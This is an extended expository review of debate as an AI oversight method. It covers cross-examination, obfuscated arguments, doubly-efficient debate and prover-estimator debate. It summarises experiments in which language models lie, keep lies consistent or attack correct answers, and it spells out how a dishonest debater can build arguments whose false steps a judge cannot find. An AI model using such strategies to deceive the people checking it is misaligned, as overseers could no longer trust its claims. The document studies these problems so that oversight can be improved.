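Irving and colleagues had already measured the effect of commitment in their 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other tried to mislead the judge. They took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, four or six in total, and couldn't fake any of them.

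In one version, the liar had to name a wrong digit at the start and convince the judge of it. In the other, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, lie not fixed | Honest wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, having to commit to one lie at the start cut the liar's share of wins from 40.3% to 14.8%. The liar lost only the freedom to switch lies during the game. It could still choose the best lie for each image, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The freedom to switch mattered most when the honest debater had to move first, where it won just 51.0% of the time with four pixels and no commitment.

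The experiment measures the value of a commitment that the rules enforce. In cross-examination, a debater has to obtain the commitment by asking questions, and the answers may be ambiguous, unlike "this is a 7". The debaters in the experiment also played much better than most real debaters could, since they tried 10,000 possible continuations before each move and could consult the judge on every one.

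### Where cross-examination might fail

Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium. A liar benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but has to give the same answers as its own copies, and the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose if they make different moves, and they cannot secretly agree on one. If they always choose rock, the other team will expect it and choose paper, but if they choose at random, they will often fail to match. Training on such a game might never converge. The problem would not arise if honesty beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time.

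The judge's instructions may also make training harder. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so proof of a single lie was enough to decide the debate. A model that still lies, but less than before, might get no reward for improving. One reader thought it would be rewarded, because the debater who lies more will usually be caught first. The reader added that a debater about to be caught will probably argue that the point is irrelevant.

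Honest debaters can contradict themselves too. Suppose an honest model gives the same answer to a question 95% of the time. If its opponent asks ten copies, there is a 40% chance that at least one gives a different answer. The rules let the opponent choose what to quote, so a judge might see a contradiction without learning that nine of the ten copies agreed. Two honest copies could also easily disagree about a question with no definite answer, such as one reader's example of whether viruses are alive.

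Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes for saved copies. One is a rule that lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer send the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. If they finish without going back again, each side must have been able to predict the other's answers, which has much the same effect as commitment. The rule requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back forever.

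The team also proposed, but had not tested, a version with two people on each side. One member of each team leaves the room. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed an answer to suit the moment, Alice's partner reads the debate up to the statement in question and answers the same question. Bob's partner then guesses which of the two answers came from Alice's partner, and Bob's team wins if the guess is right. Readers soon noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose should make this challenge. One reader suggested using yes-or-no questions instead, with Alice's team losing if she and her partner disagree. But an honest pair might disagree about an obscure question, and a dishonest pair could agree beforehand to always say yes.

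### Is a consistent lie hard work for a model?

People take longer to answer when they lie, according to research summarised by Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*. A liar has to recall the truth and hold it back while watching whether the listener believes the story. Morales and colleagues looked for a similar effect in three language models by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model wrote while reasoning. They gave the models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone who doesn't care what is true.

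All three models reasoned least when they played the truth-teller. The researchers had expected the indifferent character to need even less reasoning, since it doesn't have to work out the truth, but it needed more. The extra reasoning may therefore have come from following an odd instruction rather than from holding back the truth. The models also answered each question with no memory of the others, so the experiment measured the effort of telling a single lie, not of keeping a story consistent.

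The result was different in an experiment where nobody told the model to lie. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), the model Qwen3-235B-A22B had to work out from a set of rules and facts whether one person could contact another. A link between the two people was missing, and the model sometimes made it up. When the researchers asked a simpler question about the same missing link, the model reasoned correctly and contradicted its first answer. It also reasoned for much longer than it had on the harder question. The short follow-up question exposed the false answer, as cross-examination is supposed to do. But a careless guess could lead to the same contradiction, so the model may not have believed that its first answer was false.

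A person who lies has to remember the lie, whereas a model can reread the conversation. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told models from 2024 to deceive the user consistently, distracted them with an unrelated task and then asked a related question. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 usually lied at first, but lied again only 7–8% of the time, and only about half of these second lies were consistent with the first. When the system's operator gave the instruction, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lied again 91% of the time, and 75% of these second lies were consistent with the first. This means o1 followed about 69% of its original lies with a consistent second lie. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the weaker results may reflect difficulty with reasoning in several steps. If so, staying consistent should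 become easier as models improve.

Rereading does not help a saved copy of a debater agree with what the debater says later. The nearest test of this is *Think Before You Lie*, in which Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models for advice on the same dilemmas. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost that person a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When the researchers reworded a dilemma or had the model reason again from scratch, advice to deceive changed far more often than advice to be honest. Longer reasoning also made the models more honest, whereas people tend to become less honest when given time to think.

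If false claims in a debate were equally unstable, asking several copies would expose liars much more often than honest debaters. But the models in this study were advising someone else, did not have to defend a falsehood, and had not been trained with rewards for successful lies. A debater trained to win might learn to lie more consistently, and its copies might tell the same lie without conferring. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers told the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia, and its internal activations already pointed to "Melbourne" before it wrote the first word of its answer. Copies that start from the same text may settle on the same lie in this way.

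Researchers who try to detect deception face a similar difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that rephrasing a question often reveals what a model believes, but may not work while the model is keeping up a lie. In a debate, a model that lies consistently has still committed to one account, and its opponent can look for the false step if the argument is small enough to search.

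## How can a liar stay consistent and still escape?

Cross-examination makes a liar settle on one account, but the honest debater still has to find what is wrong with it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that a liar can often prevent this with a long argument in which a few steps are false and nobody, including the liar, knows which ones. They called this an obfuscated argument. It meets four conditions:

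1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. A small number of false steps is enough to make the argument fail.
3. Neither debater knows where those steps are, and the argument is too long to find one by checking steps at random.
4. The judge can't tell the argument from a long and correct one.

The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that the opponent of such an argument can do no better than guess at random.

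### The long computation problem

The OpenAI team had seen an earlier form of this in its 2019 debates, which Barnes and colleagues called the long computation problem. Barnes played both sides of one debate about whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. Barnes was sure that without friction the water had to go equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water should squirt farther. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly certain that the argument was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake.

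The team wanted judges to decide one small claim, because they expected this to work better on subjects the judge does not understand. The honest side could have relied on the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler and perhaps more convincing, but the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other.

Barnes and colleagues also described a liar who exaggerates a count. In the prime-counting game, Bob wins because he knows how many primes each half contains. Suppose instead that both debaters know the total for a large range, perhaps from a published table, but can count only small blocks exactly and must estimate larger ones. Alice claims eight primes too many. She estimates the number in each half, then adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to her false total. Her figure for each half is now four too high on average. Each time Bob challenges a half,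 she splits it the same way, so the excess falls to about two and then about one.

Bob knows that the total is wrong, but like the liar, he can only estimate the halves, so he picks one at random each time. After ten splits, the range consists of 1,024 blocks, and he is equally likely to end on any of them. If the liar's figures are one too high for eight blocks and correct for the rest, Bob's chance of ending on a wrong one is 8 in 1,024, or less than 1%. The liar needs fairly accurate estimates, because a bad one would leave an obvious error in some small block.

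### One false step among a million

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors besides itself. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the answer is yes, but neither knows the factors.

The liar argues that RSA-2048 has no such factors. The smaller of its two prime factors must be below its square root, so the argument only has to cover numbers up to there. The liar picks a number X in this range that the factor seems equally likely to be above or below, then makes two sub-claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none between X and the square root. One of these sub-claims is false. If the honest debater could always tell which one, they could find the factor by halving the range about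 a thousand times. RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to factor numbers this large.

In another version, from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the liar splits the range into many intervals at once and claims that none contains a factor. The liar can write this with almost no work, but the honest debater has to search every interval.

The same can be done in formal logic, where "if B then S" is false only when B is true and S is false. To defend a false claim S, the liar picks some statement B that is about 50% likely to be true and makes these two sub-claims:

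| S | B | "If B then S" | "If (if B then S), then S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

The two sub-claims together imply S, so the reasoning is valid. But if S is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. When the honest debater challenges either sub-claim, the liar defends it in the same way, with a new statement in place of B. Each level doubles the number of sub-claims, but only one at each level is false. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 sub-claims, and a debate that follows a single path ends on the false one about once in a million times. A judge who checked 1,000 of them at random would find it only about 0.1% of the time.

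The liar needs statements whose truth neither debater can determine. If the honest debater could find out whether B was true, they would know which sub-claim to attack.

Cross-examination does not help against these arguments, because it catches liars whose answers contradict each other, and this liar can answer without contradiction. Every copy of the liar says that the range of numbers it is asked about contains no factor, and all these answers are compatible. In the logic example, the copies only have to choose their statements by the same rule. The proof that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP does show that the copies' answers contain a false step, but it assumes that the honest debater has enough computing power to find it. An honest debater without that power can't find the false step, while the liar can keep its commitments with almost no effort.

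### Honest arguments can look the same

A judge who rejects every argument that is too long to check may also reject honest ones, because honest debaters may need long arguments in which every step has to be right. A liar can attack these arguments without naming a flaw.

In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest debater cites a test which shows that the number is not prime, along with a proof that the test is reliable. The proof establishes a lemma and shows that it implies the test never goes wrong on numbers of this kind. The liar replies that the proof must contain a mistake, but that it is too hard to find. The honest debater says the same about the liar's argument. If the judge checks one small step, it will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one too.

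Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because the two arguments are too easy to tell apart. Barnes told Filan that the proof is not very long, and that it is fairly obvious a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The judge can therefore take the liar's failure to find a mistake as evidence that there is none. The judge could also ban arguments that depend on factoring large numbers. But people can't always tell how easy a mistake would be to find, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

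The honest debater needs the judge to accept that if the honest argument had a flaw, anyone who looked for it would have found it. This may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. They may also know it only from having seen many similar cases, which is hard to demonstrate in a debate.

Two other rules the team had adopted do not solve the problem either. One deducts a small part of a debater's score each time it chooses which sub-claim to pursue. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will reach it and regain the lost points, while a liar who attacks a correct argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find. But against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater also keeps losing points without finding the mistake.

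The other rule lets debaters give probabilities. Suppose the liar says that a step is 99.99% likely to be true when the honest estimate is 98%. If the judge favoured whoever came closer to the truth, the liar would win 98% of the time, so the team used a scoring rule that punishes overconfidence. Debaters can also make one estimate depend on another. The honest debater can say that the first sub-claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is true, the second must be false. This states exactly what the honest debater knows, that one of the two is wrong, but doesn't help anyone find out which.

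### Arguments about icebergs and trains

Barnes and Christiano thought that a liar could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics problems they had been using, and gave examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In their general recipe, the liar looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The liar argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend a false answer easily.

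The researchers saw no easy way to find the flaws in the resulting arguments short of reading every sub-claim. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano also began writing out honest arguments for comparison. Two of these already had around 30 sub-claims each when less than half written. At the points the judge would have to decide, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

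Small doubts matter because they accumulate. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. Even at 99% per step, the chance is 74%.

Another honest argument, about three icebergs, had more than 20 sub-claims, but only one branch reached a point that the judge could decide. The researcher who wrote it expected the honest side to lose if the judge had to rule on one of the sub-claims as it stood. To avoid this, the honest debater would have had to rewrite that part to cover gravity and the iceberg's buoyancy in both water and air.

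Honest arguments become this long partly because they differ from the way experts think. Experts use concepts and instincts that save them many steps, but in a debate they have to justify these or do without them. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can prove it to a layperson with the same certainty.

Barnes gave Filan the example of a physicist who has learned that a certain kind of problem is easier to solve with conservation of energy than by adding up forces. The physicist's evidence is all the problems they have worked on. An AI debater could say that a method worked well on the first half of its training examples and on the second half, and invite its opponent to dispute one of these statements. But neither debater will remember the examples well enough to argue about either statement. Even when the method is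 good, nobody can search the argument for flaws.

### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

Irving and others had realised years earlier that finding the best move in a debate might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that liars can often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language and without obviously cheating.

They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust debate only for problems in the class MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, possibly making some random choices. If the claim is true, some proof must convince Arthur with high probability, and if it is false, he must reject any proof with high probability. MA is thus similar to NP, except that the checker can use random numbers and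 has a small chance of making a mistake. It contains roughly the problems whose answers have proofs short enough to write out and check.

The limit exists because the judge can treat the debaters' failure to find a flaw as evidence of a sound argument only if they could have found one. Debaters with polynomial time can search only arguments of polynomial length. They could write out an argument of that length in full, and a model trained to imitate human judgment could then check every step, so a complicated debate would be unnecessary.

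Debate can still handle some arguments that are far too long for a person to read, since even these may be small compared with the computation that goes into training a model. It can handle even longer arguments if they fail only when many of their steps are wrong, because random checks will probably find one of the errors. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification that is short enough or robust enough.

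*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* examines how obfuscated arguments make debate less efficient. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps by using shortcuts that people can't follow, and explaining each shortcut takes another 1,000 steps. The full explanation has a million steps. If Bob could point to a single bad shortcut and Alice had to explain only that one, she would write 2,000 steps in total. An obfuscated argument cancels this saving because Alice can answer questions that neither her shortcuts nor Bob's can settle. Neither of them then knows which answer is wrong, so Bob has to have all of them explained.

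### Can the honest debater answer?

One reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the liar's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater might not be able to give reasons. An expert may feel that an approach makes a problem needlessly messy but be unable to say why. The liar only has to fool the judge, so it doesn't matter if the expert is suspicious. Barnes told Filan that a mechanics argument that used forces where energy would be simpler might look fishy, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

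Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate. Each could then read the other's and quote any contradiction or unsupported statement to the judge. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how people would probably run debate in practice. But the time it takes grows with the length of the argument, so it does not get beyond the complexity class MA.

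*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with an AI system that writes software. In an ordinary debate, a reviewer might say that one function gives a wrong result, and the dispute might narrow to which version of a code library the company has installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the program. If the system had to write everything out first, it would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection.

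A team at Anthropic tried to reduce the damage by letting debates end without a winner. According to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the judge then doesn't have to decide a case in which neither side has made its position clear. This keeps the liar from winning, but the liar may only need a draw. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force one. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about draws as much as about losses, because a method that usually produces draws is unusable.

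It might be better to accept only arguments in which the debaters have shown they can find flaws. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a way to test this. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy says there is none, Bob can prove the copy wrong by naming the factor. This shows that Alice claims to answer questions she can't answer.

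The test works only if Bob can make up questions to which he secretly knows the answer, and if Alice can't distinguish them from the real ones. For some problems, Bob can't make up such questions. One example uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length that is very hard to reverse. The problem is to find an ending for a given text that makes its hash all zeros. To prepare a question, Bob would have to find such an ending himself, which is just as hard for him as for Alice. If he may choose the target string instead, the test becomes possible, because he can pick an ending first and then compute the hash.

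A reader raised the more basic objection that the copy of Alice could say it doesn't know. One of the researchers conceded that this would count against Alice only if the two questions were similarly difficult, and that they did not know how to usefully define similar difficulty.

Liars may also be unable to construct obfuscated arguments on many subjects. One reader noted that the liar has to spread the possible error over many sub-claims. This is easy with prime factors but may be difficult elsewhere. For example, someone who lies about the meaning of a text in an unknown language might soon run into contradictions. Perhaps people could learn to recognise which subjects allow such arguments.

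The response was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. Whenever the task is to find the best option, Alice can present the best one she has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can often expose this by working somewhat longer than she did. Factoring is much harder for him because he has nothing to show the judge until he finds a factor.

### How well have researchers tested this?

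*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the early experiments and is therefore a likely outcome of training in some settings. That is a strong reading of the evidence. The problem did arise unplanned in the debate about the pipes, but Barnes and Christiano built their main physics examples on purpose to see whether obfuscation could be done. When a reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, Barnes answered that they had not done so systematically. Barnes later told Filan that the team had written a number of such arguments and found them convincing, but had not established the result in a way that others should necessarily believe. But Barnes also suspected that people are not naturally good at this strategy and that AI models might be better at it.

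Early experiments with language models could hardly have detected the problem. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, these experiments focused on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A debater who knows an answer is wrong can usually find and quote a passage that contradicts it, so there is little room for a flaw that neither side can locate.

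However, critics can learn to make vague accusations. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy* (July 2026) describes training runs on competition mathematics in which the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, general terms, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions. The critic succeeded by using forceful language and having the last word, so the runs do not show how a judge would respond to the same accusation against a long argument.

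In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) came closer to the problem by training small language models on a debate protocol designed to remove the advantage of obfuscation. The models barely learned to debate this way. The model that estimated whether sub-claims were true stayed around 60% accuracy, and the model that broke claims down often produced sub-claims that had little to do with the original. To save computation, Guan and Hou kept the debates short, which ruled out the long chains of sub-claims in which obfuscation arises. They also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation.

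The experiment therefore can't show whether the protocol works against this problem. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still described it as a major obstacle for debate theory, although newer protocols avoid it for some kinds of argument. Guan and Hou recommend a direct test once the models can play the game reliably. The test would use long arguments with hidden flaws, in which some branches are much harder to check than others, and measure how often the debaters expose the flaws.

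## Can new rules let an honest debater win without outcomputing the liar?

A dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to exploit the 2018 theory's assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Later protocols therefore have to let the honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses more. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have proposed two main ways of doing this. In one, a debater writes out its whole argument so that the opponent can check every step. In the other, the opponent says how doubtful each part of the argument is and doesn't have to find the flaw.

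### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their 2023 protocol doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. It applies to tasks that a model can carry out by following instructions, including some instructions that call for human judgement. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The model must search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws (a matter of judgement), keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse the results statistically.

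If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the debate would go like this:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Where a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob works through the same instructions and names a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge reads only that step and whatever it directly depends on, and asks a real person if it is a matter of judgement.
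4. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. If it is right, Alice wins.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of the steps she wrote down must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the task himself and comparing. Extra computing power therefore doesn't help Alice. To argue this way that RSA-2048 is prime, she would have to write out a check of more than 10³⁰⁸ numbers.

The table shows how the work grows according to the theorems, leaving out constant factors. *T* is the number of steps in the task, *S* is the memory it needs, *l* is the length of a question to a person, and *K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's answers.

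| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers, no cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| Consistent answers, cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |
| Varying answers, cross-examination | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

In the first two settings, being honest takes little more computation than doing the task. For a million steps, log *T* is about 20. The number of human judgements does not grow with the size of the task, so a contract of 10,000 clauses needs no more of them than a contract of ten.

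### When people disagree

People answer the same question differently, so under cross-examination the protocol treats an uncertain step as random, and Alice states the probability of each outcome. Suppose she estimates that 75% of people would say a caffeine study is flawed, and Bob objects. The judge then asks many people. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the conclusion of Alice's steps. The honest side wins at least 60% of these debates, and the majority verdict becomes more reliable as the debate is repeated.

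But small errors in Alice's probabilities can add up. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 separate judgements all come out as yes. The conclusion is certain if every yes is certain, but it has only a 37% chance if each yes has a 99.9% chance. Alice could therefore change the result greatly by misstating each probability by a tenth of a percentage point. The judge would need a great many answers to notice an error that small.

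Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a change in the probabilities of people's answers can change the probability of the conclusion by at most *K* times as much. In the example with 1,000 judgements, *K* is at least 632. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with *K*², so asking people all 1,000 questions would take fewer judgements. The protocol saves work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

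Even then, a "constant" can be large. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* equal to 1, the judge collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question and checks whether Alice's probability is right to within one part in 600. The theorem is about growth rates, and a more careful analysis could probably reduce these figures, but a developer could not run the protocol as written with human raters. The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some questions.

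### Arguments short enough to write out

Alice may also come up with the plan herself and argue in writing that it is correct. The judge then needs no more human judgements than before. However, the theorem covers only the work the honest debater does once it has the plan, not the work of finding it.

Doubly-efficient debate therefore covers problems whose solutions a very patient person could check by reading a complete argument of manageable length. This is essentially the class MA, the limit that Barnes and Christiano found for debaters with realistic computing power. They doubted that such problems needed a debate. Debate is easier to justify under this protocol, because a real person decides the disputed step and the debaters' predictions of human judgement only have to be good enough to find that step.

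But the protocol loses the main advantage of the original game, in which a short debate could settle an argument that nobody ever wrote out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether an intermediate protocol could always give the honest side a strategy it has enough compute to carry out, without anyone having to write out the whole argument.

### An opponent who may be unsure

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol, developed with Georgios Piliouras, that is meant to let an honest debater win without outcomputing the liar. It compares an obfuscated argument to a computer program written as one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the program contains bugs without being able to say where, and the program's author may not know either. In earlier debate protocols, the reviewer loses for failing to point to a bug, whereas in prover-estimator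 debate the reviewer only has to estimate how likely each part is to work.

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The rules below follow the July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which also acknowledges an error in the original main theorem:

1. Alice says whether the claim under debate is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is true. Alice receives a small starting bonus, which is larger the more Bob agrees with her.
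2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims. He can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.
5. The judge works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses as much.
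6. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim and Bob's probability for it.
7. In the last round, a person's answer takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. The stakes rise with each round, so a debater whose lie is exposed late loses more than the lie gained earlier.

Suppose the claim is that most of nine studies found that a drug works. It is true, because six of them did. Alice says so, and a person can check any single study. The starting bonus is worth at most 1/9, the comparison of Bob's two estimates has a weight of 1/3, and the human check has a weight of 1. The table shows Alice's average reward if she is honest throughout:

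| What Bob does | Starting bonus | Comparison | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the claim 100% and judges every study correctly | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Gives the claim 10%, then judges every study correctly | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Gives the claim 10%, then adjusts the studies to match | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

In the second row, Bob's correct judgements of the studies imply that the claim is certain, which is 90 percentage points more than he first said, and a third of 0.9 is 0.3. In the third row, Bob tries to stay consistent. The claim fails only if at least two of the six favourable studies are wrong, so he has to say there is a 90% chance of this. He therefore expects at least 1.8 of the six to be wrong on average, and must give at least one of them a 70% or lower probability of being right. Alice chooses that study and says the estimate is too low. A person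 confirms that the study supports the drug, and she gains 0.3. In both cases, Bob does worse than if he had told the truth.

### Why Bob need not know where the flaw is

Now suppose Alice lies by saying that a program works. She divides it into 100 parts. Both debaters know that exactly one part is broken, but not which one. In the older game, Bob would have to choose one part to challenge and would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

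Here, Bob says that the program has no chance of working, that exactly one part is broken and that each part is 99% likely to work. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then has to choose a part and say whether Bob's 99% is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, which averages out to zero. Saying it is too high also gains her nothing on average. She has also lost the starting bonus she would have received for admitting that the program is broken.

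Bob wins here because his estimates describe exactly what both debaters know. If Alice knew which part was broken, she could choose it, say that 99% was too high and gain 0.99. She would be rewarded for planting a flaw that Bob couldn't find. When a reader raised this case in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving replied that in the theory, both debaters have the same set of heuristics, as when both are copies of one model, and that Alice should be unable to hide anything if Bob can also see her thoughts or context. He agreed that the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

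For more complex lies, the proof has to show that suitable estimates exist. It starts with Bob giving every combination of answers the same probability, then corrects his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. It shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. The resulting strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's, as long as each claim has few sub-claims. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is about 134 million for nine sub-claims and has 91 digits for 100. Bob may need far less computation in a particular case, as the example of the broken program shows.

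Nobody can use the proof's procedure to find Bob's strategy, because each correction requires knowing the true answers, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges. The theorem therefore guarantees that a computationally feasible way to refute the liar exists, but training has to find it.

### Stability and the limits of the guarantee

Bob's way of defeating the lie also works against some true claims. Suppose all 100 parts of the program work, and Alice truthfully says so. Bob can still claim that exactly one is broken and give each part a 99% chance of working. He is completely wrong about the program but only one percentage point off on any part. Alice can choose a part and have a person confirm that it works, but she gains only 0.01.

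The protocol therefore works for honest debaters only if their arguments are stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, when the answer to each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing. The argument about nine studies has ρ = 3. The argument about 100 parts has ρ = 100, since any single error overturns it. Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim that might come up.

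Under these conditions, an honest Alice receives an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with *d* levels of sub-claims, however much computing power Bob has. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can limit her average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. This second guarantee does not require stability. If the conditions for honest arguments hold for nearly all questions, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium. If her reward stays too low, the developers can tell that training has not succeeded.

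The guarantee against lying holds only on average over a set of questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. Li and colleagues contrast this with a worst-case guarantee, under which Bob could find the flaw in each false claim separately.

It also assumes that Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response, so the relevant equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Bob can refute any strategy Alice might adopt, but he may need a different strategy each time, just as each move in rock-paper-scissors is beaten by a different one. If Bob has learned to refute one style of lying, he may therefore fail when Alice switches to another. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always plays against an opponent who has adapted to her.

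### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Barnes, who had first described the problem together with Christiano, was impressed by the technical work but called the paper's title "a bit misleading" in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes wrote that the result should not change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem. Barnes expected a new title in the next version, but the 2026 revision has the same title.

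Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked why the result should not change people's minds. Under the new rules, a liar can't gain from an obfuscated argument, so the problem no longer threatens soundness, only completeness, because some honest debaters can't win with the arguments they have. Pfau thought this would be news to most people who knew about the problem.

Barnes replied that the problem had always been one of completeness. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to accept the honest arguments that look the same, and the new protocol does not provide one for their original examples. For instance, the proof that a primality test is reliable is unstable because it fails if any step is wrong. Yet the debaters in that example understand the mathematics well enough that they would quickly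 find any bad step. Barnes would like a protocol that could recognise this kind of understanding.

Barnes is right about the original examples, and Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. But the protocol uses Bob's estimates and the scoring to determine which arguments are suspicious, whereas under Barnes's simple rule the judge has to decide. This difference matters most on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

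Much now depends on how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that they can if there is enough independent evidence. Their proof uses John von Neumann's method of building a reliable system from unreliable parts by majority vote. Barnes suspected that the honest debaters in the physics experiments could have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A liar could then present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

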